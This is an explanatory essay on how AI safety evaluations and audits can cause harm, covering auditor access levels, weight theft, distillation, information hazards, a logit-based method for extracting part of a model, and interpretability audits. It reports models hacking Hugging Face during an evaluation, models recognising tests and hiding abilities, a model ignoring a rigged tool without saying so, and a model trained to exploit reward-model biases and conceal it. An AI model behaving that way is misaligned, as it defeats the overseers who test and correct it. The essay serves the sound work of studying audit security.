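# When verifying an AI system's safety creates new hazards

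## How a safety check can cause harm

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangers before release, and often afterwards. They check, for example, whether a system would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its protections hold against a person determined to get round them. Governments and independent organisations also run tests. These tests are meant to prevent harm, but some of them cause it. Testers need access that a thief could also use, and a test for weapons knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. Tests can also affect people who had no part in them. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models in one of its evaluations had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

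### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. It learns its behaviour through training, rather than having programmers write it line by line. During training, software adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the outputs improve. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

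A model's developer is the company that trained it and holds its weights. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Once weights are published, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way to withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Stolen copies cannot be recalled either.

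*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "safeguard" for any protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. For a released language model, the main safeguards are training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use it. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so a thief who runs the model's weights elsewhere avoids both, and further training can remove the refusals. Theft of the weights is therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

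### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability test asks whether the model could help cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The answer depends on who wants the help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares each harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height, and gives each person or group a ladder whose rungs are money, expertise, materials and equipment. A model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies missing rungs. A state laboratory may already have nearly all of them, while a novice may lack so many that good advice changes little.

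Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools already available. To measure it, they give some participants the model and others only an existing tool, such as an internet connection, and compare how the two groups perform on the same task.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Much of this work is searching for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards.

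An audit is a broader check, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet particular criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors also to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, using information the public never sees. An outside auditor is a person or body independent of the developer. This independence matters because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

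Checks of these kinds do change decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because an unsafe model may pass a poor test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that, as of mid-2025, tests could not generally rule out a given harmful capability.

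### How much an auditor can see

Giving auditors more access to a model can improve a test. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. White-box access covers the weights, all the activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

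Specialists disagree about how to classify fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, while Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert count it as grey-box in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. "Grey-box" suits a discussion of theft better, because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface without handing over the weights.

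Deeper access makes for better checks. Casper and colleagues explain that white-box auditors, unlike black-box auditors, can run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, and use interpretability, the study of a model's internals to explain what it represents and why it acts as it does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect expanded access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. They also count information about the model and time to study it as forms of access. Both can be scarce. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

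The same paper acknowledges that more access to the model creates more opportunities to tamper with it, work out its design or steal its weights. Hurel and colleagues sorted types of access by risk, with altering a model's internals at the top and only querying it near the bottom, and found no type free of risk. Still, close scrutiny does not always require handing the model over. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

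### Information hazards

Besides the risk of theft, a safety check can cause harm through the accurate knowledge it produces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard", which he defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Several of Bostrom's categories fit safety checks closely. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; the answer key to a weapons-knowledge test could be one. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because merely learning that something is possible may encourage a capable group to try it. An announcement that a model has done something dangerous could have this effect. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts. Someone who wants to do harm faces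 a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and anything that points to the good ones saves a long search. Bostrom argues that the better defenders concentrate on their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

A check may also create hazardous information that nobody had before. Bostrom makes this point about military research, where a country that develops a new weapon may end up facing it once rivals copy the design. The closest equivalent in AI testing is elicitation, which means drawing out the most dangerous performance a model is capable of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share, even though companies and countries share an interest in warning one another about the dangers they find.

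These hazards don't amount to a general case for secrecy. Bostrom catalogued ways information can cause harm, but left open how common or serious they are. He observes that "ignorance carries its own dangers", often greater ones, that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. The last warning applies directly to AI developers, who have commercial reasons to limit auditors' access. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

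### Five routes from a check to harm

A safety check can do harm in five main ways:

- Access exposes the model: an auditor, or a thief using an auditor's account, may copy the weights or learn enough to imitate the model.
- Work on internals exposes how to alter the model: research that explains what produces a behaviour, including a refusal, may help someone with a copy to change it.
- The test holds hazardous knowledge: its questions, model answers and scoring notes can be dangerous if they get out.
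- The test run acts on the world: a model that can use software tools may reach real systems and damage them.
- The published result teaches attackers: a report that demonstrates a weakness also shows readers how to exploit it.

Four of these involve information reaching the wrong people, and leaked weights are a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. A test run can cause harm even if nobody learns anything from it, so keeping the results confidential does not prevent that harm.

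### What a check is worth

The hazard a safety check creates can offset some of its benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would do 100 units of harm if nobody found it. A check finds the flaw 60% of the time, and the developer then fixes it, so the check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3.0 units of harm. But the auditor's access carries a 0.5% chance of a leak that would do 200 units of harm, which adds an average of 0.005 × 200 = 1.0 unit. Overall, the check reduces harm by an average of 2.0 units.

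In a second version, the auditor has deeper access, which raises the detection rate to 70% and the chance of a leak to 1%. A third version keeps the deeper access and adds a protective measure that cuts the chance of a leak to 0.3%.

| Version of the check | Harm prevented | Cost of leak risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Deeper access | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Deeper access with protection | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

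The developer should judge deeper access by its marginal effect, the difference that one more step makes. The extra access prevents another 0.5 units of harm but causes another 1.0, so the developer should have stopped at limited access, even though the deeper check's net benefit of 1.5 is better than nothing. The same reasoning already governs debate about published weights. The *International AI Safety Report* records a broad consensus that people should judge the risk of releasing them against the alternatives that already exist.

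The same marginal comparison applies to each added auditor. If several auditors have limited access and each independently catches 60% of what the others missed, a second auditor prevents a further 1.2 units of harm and adds about 1.0 in leak risk, which is barely worthwhile. A third prevents only about 0.5 units and adds the same leak risk, so adding auditors beyond the second increases total harm.

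As the bottom row of the table shows, protecting the deeper access recovers 1.4 units, whereas retreating to limited access recovers 0.5. Some of that advantage comes from comparing a protected check with an unprotected one. If the same measure also cut the leak risk of limited access by 70%, limited access would be worth 2.7, and the lead of deeper access would shrink to 0.2. Even so, on these numbers, protecting deeper access is better than restricting it. Hurel and colleagues reach a similar view through different reasoning, preferring protections fitted to the particular threat over blanket limits on access. The main candidates are structured access (use of a model through a controlled channel), secure enclaves (hardware that hides what it is processing) and staged disclosure (release of findings in steps).

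The example assumes probabilities that are unknown in real decisions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of a serious flaw were 10% instead of 5%, limited and deeper access would do equally well even without protection, and above 10% deeper access would do better. If the chance were under about 1.7%, the limited check would do more harm than good. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by outside evaluators are unlikely and the risks probably manageable, but they give no measured rate to support this judgement. Hurel and colleagues based their risk ratings on published research and on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. They call the ratings indicative, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that there is little public reporting of incidents.

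The detection rate is also hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden during testing. More realistic tests might help, but they create their own hazard when the model can take actions. The CSIS guide advises against perfect copies of sensitive real-world settings, citing recent containment failures.

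Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside AI companies bear both the benefits and the risks of systems they can hardly scrutinise. A developer that admits an auditor bears much of the commercial loss if its secrets leak, while many of the people protected by finding a flaw are outsiders, so it has reason to allow too little access. When it runs a risky test on its own premises, it keeps the results but an accident may harm outsiders, so it has reason to take too little care.

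## Outside auditors' access and the theft of model weights

Most outside auditors of closed models work with black-box access, which gives a thief little to take but also weakens the audit. The case for deeper access depends on how much more an auditor could find with it and how much it would raise the chance of theft.

### Why black-box audits mislead

A black-box auditor studies a model by trying inputs, but a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, so the results depend on how they write their questions. A model may do well on a test set and still fail on something unusual, such as a jailbreak or the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model). A single bad answer proves that a flaw exists, but this kind of testing can't prove that there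 is none.

Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. A question may pass through an input filter, the model, and an output filter. If no harmful answer comes back, the auditor may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge, had it and refused, or gave an answer that the output filter blocked. These cases look the same to a customer, but they differ greatly if someone steals the model, because the stolen weights don't include the filters. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

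Auditors with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, which is usually more efficient than trial and error. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, by using white-box methods on an openly available model and then reusing the results. The advantage is smaller for language models than for image systems, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts, which makes gradients harder to apply. Some black-box attacks on language models, including ones that people write by hand, are competitive with white-box attacks. Casper and colleagues want auditors to use both kinds because each finds failures that the other tends to miss.

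### What each level of access adds

Charnock and colleagues apply this reasoning to dangerous-capability tests and propose three levels of access, each of which adds to the one before.

Their lowest level of access is black-box, but it offers more than a customer gets. Before release, the auditor can query a version of the model without refusal training, switch off the filters, and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This makes it much easier to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Coverage is still a problem, because the auditor sees only the answers to the questions he or she thought to ask.

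The middle level adds grey-box access, including fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output. The probabilities help auditors detect abilities that appear only rarely. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An auditor who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing that answer, while an auditor who can read the probabilities sees the 2% after asking once. Fine-tuning brings out dormant abilities, which gives auditors a better estimate of the most the model can do.

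At the highest level of access, the auditor can read and change all the activations, use the gradients, and fine-tune the model towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that tests of inputs and outputs had missed. The auditor can also check the activations for signs that the model is hiding an ability.

The evidence for this level comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model. Its benefits and risks for the most advanced closed systems are therefore extrapolations. Charnock and colleagues regard the middle level as "clearly within reach" for leading companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They suggest the highest level for models much more capable than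 their predecessors, or when a release decision depends on the results.

### Testing what a thief could do

An audit of a released product measures what customers can do with it, but a thief could also run the model without filters and train it further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training, which had only suppressed the harmful abilities. An auditor therefore has to be able to fine-tune the model and test the result to find out how much damage a theft would do.

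The developer can let an auditor fine-tune the model without handing over the weights. The developer runs the fine-tuning on its own machines with the auditor's training examples, then lets the auditor question the altered model. Testing the version without refusal training is an easier approximation, but it may miss abilities that only further training would bring out.

If thieves almost never succeed, a model that is dangerous only after theft may be safe enough to release. But testing for that danger is still useful, because the dormant abilities can return without theft. Jailbreaks can bring them back, and some developers sell fine-tuning to customers, who can then remove the safety training themselves. Developers can also use the result to decide how much to spend on guarding the weights. The result is best read as a lower bound on what a thief could do, because a thief can work on a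 stolen model for years, while Charnock and colleagues treat 20 working days as a reasonable minimum for an audit.

### How access exposes a model

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy its weights. A dishonest auditor, or an intruder using an honest auditor's account, would have to reach a machine that holds the weights, read the files, and transfer them out without being stopped. Black-box access should not allow this, because the auditor can only send the model questions and receive its answers.

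Developers can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, in which they send the model a large number of questions, record the answers, and train another model to reproduce them. This often costs a small fraction of what it took to develop those abilities. In 2025 OpenAI stated that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, may have distilled OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's ordinary customer interface, not illegal access. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

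An auditor's black-box account adds little risk for a model that is on sale, because customers can already attempt distillation. It adds more if the model is unreleased or lacks refusal training. Access to probabilities and full written reasoning also increases the risk, because each answer provides more information for training an imitation of the model.

A rival may also rebuild a model from knowledge of how the developer made it, such as the training methods, the choice and filtering of data, and the techniques for shaping the model's behaviour. The rival still has to pay for its own training run, but it can skip many failed experiments. An auditor who has read the developer's documents could reveal these details without having had access to the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

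Honest auditors can expose a model if someone steals their credentials, the passwords or digital keys that prove who they are. The intruder can then do whatever the auditor's account allows, and may use it to gain wider access. Hurel and colleagues give an example from ordinary business software. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen digital keys belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. The hackers used the keys to take large volumes of those companies' data. Because each company had already given the chatbot access, the hackers did not need to break into each one separately.

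If nobody closes an auditor's account when the audit ends, a former employee of the auditor or an intruder may keep using it, and the developer may no longer be watching. Even weak access becomes more valuable over time, since someone who can only query the model can collect many more answers in a year than in a month. Developers can set accounts to expire automatically, so this is one of the easier problems to prevent.

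### How the RUSI taskforce rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues drew up their ratings through a taskforce of 39 experts, some of them from leading developers. The Royal United Services Institute convened the taskforce for three workshops between October and December 2025, and Hurel and colleagues published the results in May 2026. The taskforce considered only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings do not cover government testers.

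The report names seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model, including by distillation
- rebuilding the model from knowledge of how it was made
- tampering with the model
- getting round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

It treats real-world misuse, which it calls "weaponisation", as an outcome of these. It then uses a matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The table below gives the ratings for five types of access and the risks most relevant to theft. A dash means the taskforce gave no rating.

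| Type of access | Theft | Rebuilding | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Continuing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
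| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rank query access and access to evaluation results among the least risky types overall. They rank write access, the ability to change a model's internals, as the riskiest, mainly because they rate it high for tampering, getting round safeguards and misuse, risks the table doesn't cover. For theft alone, they rate read access high and write access only medium.

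A developer can reduce the danger of tampering by giving the auditor a separate copy of the model and deleting it afterwards, since tampering does most harm when the altered model goes on to serve customers. This does not prevent theft, because a thief can copy the weights from the separate copy as easily as from the original. To prevent theft, the developer has to control what the auditor can read and take away.

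A "high" rating means that the type of access is a main route to the harm, and that an attacker would find the harm much more difficult to cause without it. The ratings don't measure how likely or how large a harm is, so two risks rated medium could differ a hundredfold in how often they occur. The ratings are indicative, and Hurel and colleagues want real incident data to replace some of the judgement behind them. Google's support for the project is some reason for caution, since developers benefit when access looks dangerous, although the report argues against blanket restrictions.

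### What output scores reveal

Even a model's outputs can reveal part of its structure. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrated this on commercial models.

Just before a language model produces a word, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix, a grid of weights that stays the same for every input, to get a score for every possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of words and word fragments, while the hidden vector has perhaps a few thousand numbers. Because those few thousand numbers determine all the scores, the scores cannot vary independently.

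A tiny model shows the effect. Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the vocabulary has five words. The fixed matrix might produce these scores:

- word 1: *a*
- word 2: *b*
- word 3: *a* + *b*
- word 4: 2*a* − *b*
- word 5: *a* + 3*b*

Three inputs might then give the following results.

| Input | Hidden vector | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
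| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| C | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

An outsider sees only the five scores for each input. The scores for C are exactly the scores for A plus the scores for B, and every other input would also give some multiple of A's scores plus some multiple of B's. If the five scores could vary independently, the outsider would need five lists to describe every possible result, but here two are enough. The outsider can therefore conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers. In mathematical terms, the scores span only as many dimensions as the hidden vector has.

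The outsider can also recover the fixed matrix from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates. The outsider cannot tell whether the model stores *a* and *b* or *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because the matrix could be adjusted to give identical scores. Probabilities are almost as informative as raw scores, because their logarithms differ from the scores only by an amount that is the same for every word, which adds at most one dimension.

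Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in query fees. They found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also worked out the vector length for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. This was a theft of weights through a public interface, but the final matrix is only one of many layers, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone.

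Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI, for example, restricted how customers could combine the feature that reported probabilities with another that adjusted them. Such limits also hinder safety testing, because honest auditors use the same probabilities to measure rare behaviour. A developer can avoid some of this problem by keeping the limits for the public and lifting them for approved auditors, whose queries it can monitor.

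Deeper access reveals more about a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to infer its parameters. Casper and colleagues argue that giving an auditor a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but that certain combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct weights the developer never shared. A simple ban on sharing weights is therefore a poor rule, and a developer has to consider what an auditor could calculate from everything the interface returns.

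### How strongly developers guard weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
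| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND describes a level 3 attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and a level 5 attacker as about a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Google DeepMind adopted the levels in the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Hurel and colleagues use their own scale of high, medium and low, but they cite the RAND study as evidence that read access can lead to theft.

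Giving an outside auditor access complicates a developer's claim to have reached a security level. If a developer protects its own systems to level 3 but lets an auditor download the weights to an office protected to level 1, an amateur may be able to steal them. If the auditor has only a black-box account, the same weak office exposes much less, because an intruder can only ask the model questions. The more an auditor's account can reach, the more the auditor's security matters. RAND recommends both reducing the number of people who can access the weights and bringing in outside specialists to test the defences, and these recommendations can conflict.

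The size of the weights offers one defence that works against outsiders and insiders alike. The files for a large model may take up about a terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the developer allows only 100 megabytes a day to leave the machines that hold them, copying the whole model would take

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 days,

or more than 27 years. The limit leaves room for ordinary audit results, which are mostly text. Anthropic announced controls on outbound data in May 2025, as part of a set of stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4.

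The calculation depends on the thief needing all the data and having only one way to get it out. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would need 2,500 days. If ten accounts each had a separate allowance, that time would fall to 250 days, so the limit should apply to all outgoing traffic together. It also has to cover administrators and physical storage devices, or a thief could bypass it.

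Even a perfectly enforced limit would not stop distillation. A limit of 100 megabytes a day lets out about 25 million tokens (words or word fragments), at roughly four bytes each. A thief could take 750 million in a month, enough for a substantial set of training examples. The limit would also fail to protect training secrets, which may fit in a few pages. Limits on the number of queries and checks for suspicious patterns are better suited to these threats. Developers can also keep auditors' work on machines they control, through remote interfaces, on-site visits or secure enclaves.

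### What the record shows

The best-known leak after controlled sharing involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone soon posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The case is strong evidence against sending out copies and relying on recipients to keep them private, but much weaker evidence against an audit in which the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the approved researchers received the files themselves. They were also a broad group, whereas a developer might choose a single auditor under a strict contract.

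A more recent case involved a tester's access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited it to selected companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. The group also used details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to find the model.

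Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. No report describes anyone copying the weights. The group used the model without permission, and Bloomberg's source said that the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks. Still, the case involved two of the dangers described above, since the group got in with a tester's credentials and reportedly still had access about two weeks after the announcement. An account that worked only for the models its owner was testing would have been less useful to the group.

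The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that a leak was "bound to happen" because about 40 companies, and so probably thousands of people, had permission to use the model. Lindner also inferred that China must already have gained access, but offered no direct evidence. His argument about numbers is sounder, but it applies to any wide release to trusted partners, and most of these companies were looking for flaws in their own software, not auditing the model. An audit by one small team exposes a model to far fewer people.

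There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing a closed model's weights through an outside auditor. This is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about the risk of full white-box audits, since Charnock and colleagues found that none had taken place on closed models. The record may also be incomplete, because companies have little obligation to report incidents and a skilled thief may go unnoticed.

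Even if no audit led to a theft, it would take many audits to show that the risk is low. Suppose developers had completed 100 comparable audits and could be sure that no theft had occurred. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per audit. Showing that the rate was below 0.5%, the figure used for limited access in the invented example earlier, would take about 600 audits without a theft. The current record is too short for this, so for now decisions about deeper access have to rest mainly on how the access works and what it allows.

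Some supporters of deeper access reply that developers already accept similar risks from their own staff. Casper and colleagues argue that enforceable rules, like those for financial auditors, could reduce the risk from AI auditors to a comparable level. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. A public case gives this some support. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage for allegedly stealing information about the computer systems Google uses to train its models. But the case and the recruitment argument both concern knowledge, and neither shows that employees are more likely than auditors to steal weights. Casper and colleagues also doubt that developers could hold auditors to their obligations as firmly as they hold employees to theirs without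 new laws.

The risk from auditors also comes on top of the risk from employees. Suppose 200 employees can reach a model's weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, for a total risk of about 2%. Five auditors with the same access and reliability would add 0.05 percentage points. If each auditor were ten times as likely to leak, they would add 0.5 points. Cutting the number of employees with access to 20 would reduce the employees' risk to 0.2%. The auditors would then account for a much larger share of the total, although the risk they add would be the same.

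## Access to a model's internals for interpretability

Interpretability is the main reason for an auditor to ask for white-box access. A model's activations can contain information that never appears in its answers, so an auditor who reads them may catch a model that only appears to behave well. But the activations also reveal information about the model itself, which makes them useful to a competitor or a thief.

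### How an auditor reads a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier that an auditor trains to detect signs of something, such as a lie, in the activations. To train a probe for lies, the auditor collects replies known to be honest or false, records the activations behind each, and looks for a formula that separates the two groups.

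Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and honest replies gave (1, 4) and (2, 5) while lies gave (5, 1) and (6, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives −3 for each honest reply and +4 for each lie. A new reply that gives (4, 2) scores +2, so it looks like a lie. Real probes weigh thousands of numbers at once, but they have the same weakness, because the auditor still needs examples of what the probe is supposed to detect.

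Other tools don't need labelled examples. A model normally applies a fixed matrix to its last hidden vector to score every possible next word, but an auditor can also apply that matrix to earlier layers. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used this method on models that gave hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", its probability peaked at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. A sparse autoencoder, another common tool, splits each activation into a few features that tend to correspond to recognisable topics.

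An auditor can change an activation and see whether the output changes, which tests whether the model was using the information in that activation. Gradients help show which parts of an input most influenced an output. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest using gradients to detect discrimination and to find phrases that trigger a backdoor.

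*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents tools built at Anthropic that describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Each tool consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation. The other, which has only the model's early layers, rebuilds the activation from that description. Training adjusts both copies to minimise ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt activation *ĥ*. An uninformative description leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

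### What the outputs left out

Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Researchers could not tell from the reply alone how Claude had arrived at that answer. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the calculation tool's. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an answer, supported this explanation.

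The audit also looked for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. For each response in 16 sets of evaluations, the researchers sampled 50 tokens and checked whether any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. In ten of the sets, more than 5% of responses had at least one such description. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned an evaluation in writing, so an auditor who read only the outputs would have had no reason to doubt the results.

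The 5% threshold is low, since 4% of ordinary coding sessions met the same condition. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the measured rate fell or stayed the same in every case, which is stronger evidence. The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other means.

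### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested the value of deeper access with an "auditing game". They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model through an API, failed.

The hidden objective was to exploit the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, to plant this objective, the researchers invented an academic paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They put documents about the paper into the training data, then trained the language model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

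The result favours deeper access, but four teams are a small sample, and the winners had two advantages at once. Later work at Anthropic, which used AI agents instead of human teams, suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only when it had been trained on the documents about the invented paper, so the autoencoder may have worked partly as a way of searching those documents.

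Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the exercise in 2026 with tools trained without the documents. Agents that could use the language descriptions sometimes identified the cause without any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Searching the early training documents worked so well on its own that adding the descriptions gave no benefit. The RUSI taskforce rated access to training data a high risk for both rebuilding and accidental exposure, so a tool that makes the data unnecessary means auditors need access to one fewer sensitive item, though in this case the developer had to build the tool from the model's weights.

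### How much access each audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho separated the value of access from the value of an auditor's other resources. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks, varying how many of the model's layers a probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times.

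In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For example, if a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. In the manipulation task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the remaining task, it had to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie.

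Goyal and colleagues scored the manipulation and lie tasks by the probability that a probe ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of seeing more internals | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough |
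| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so it makes sense that access to its internals adds little to a fairness audit. A developer could withhold that access and offer more queries instead, with little loss of accuracy.

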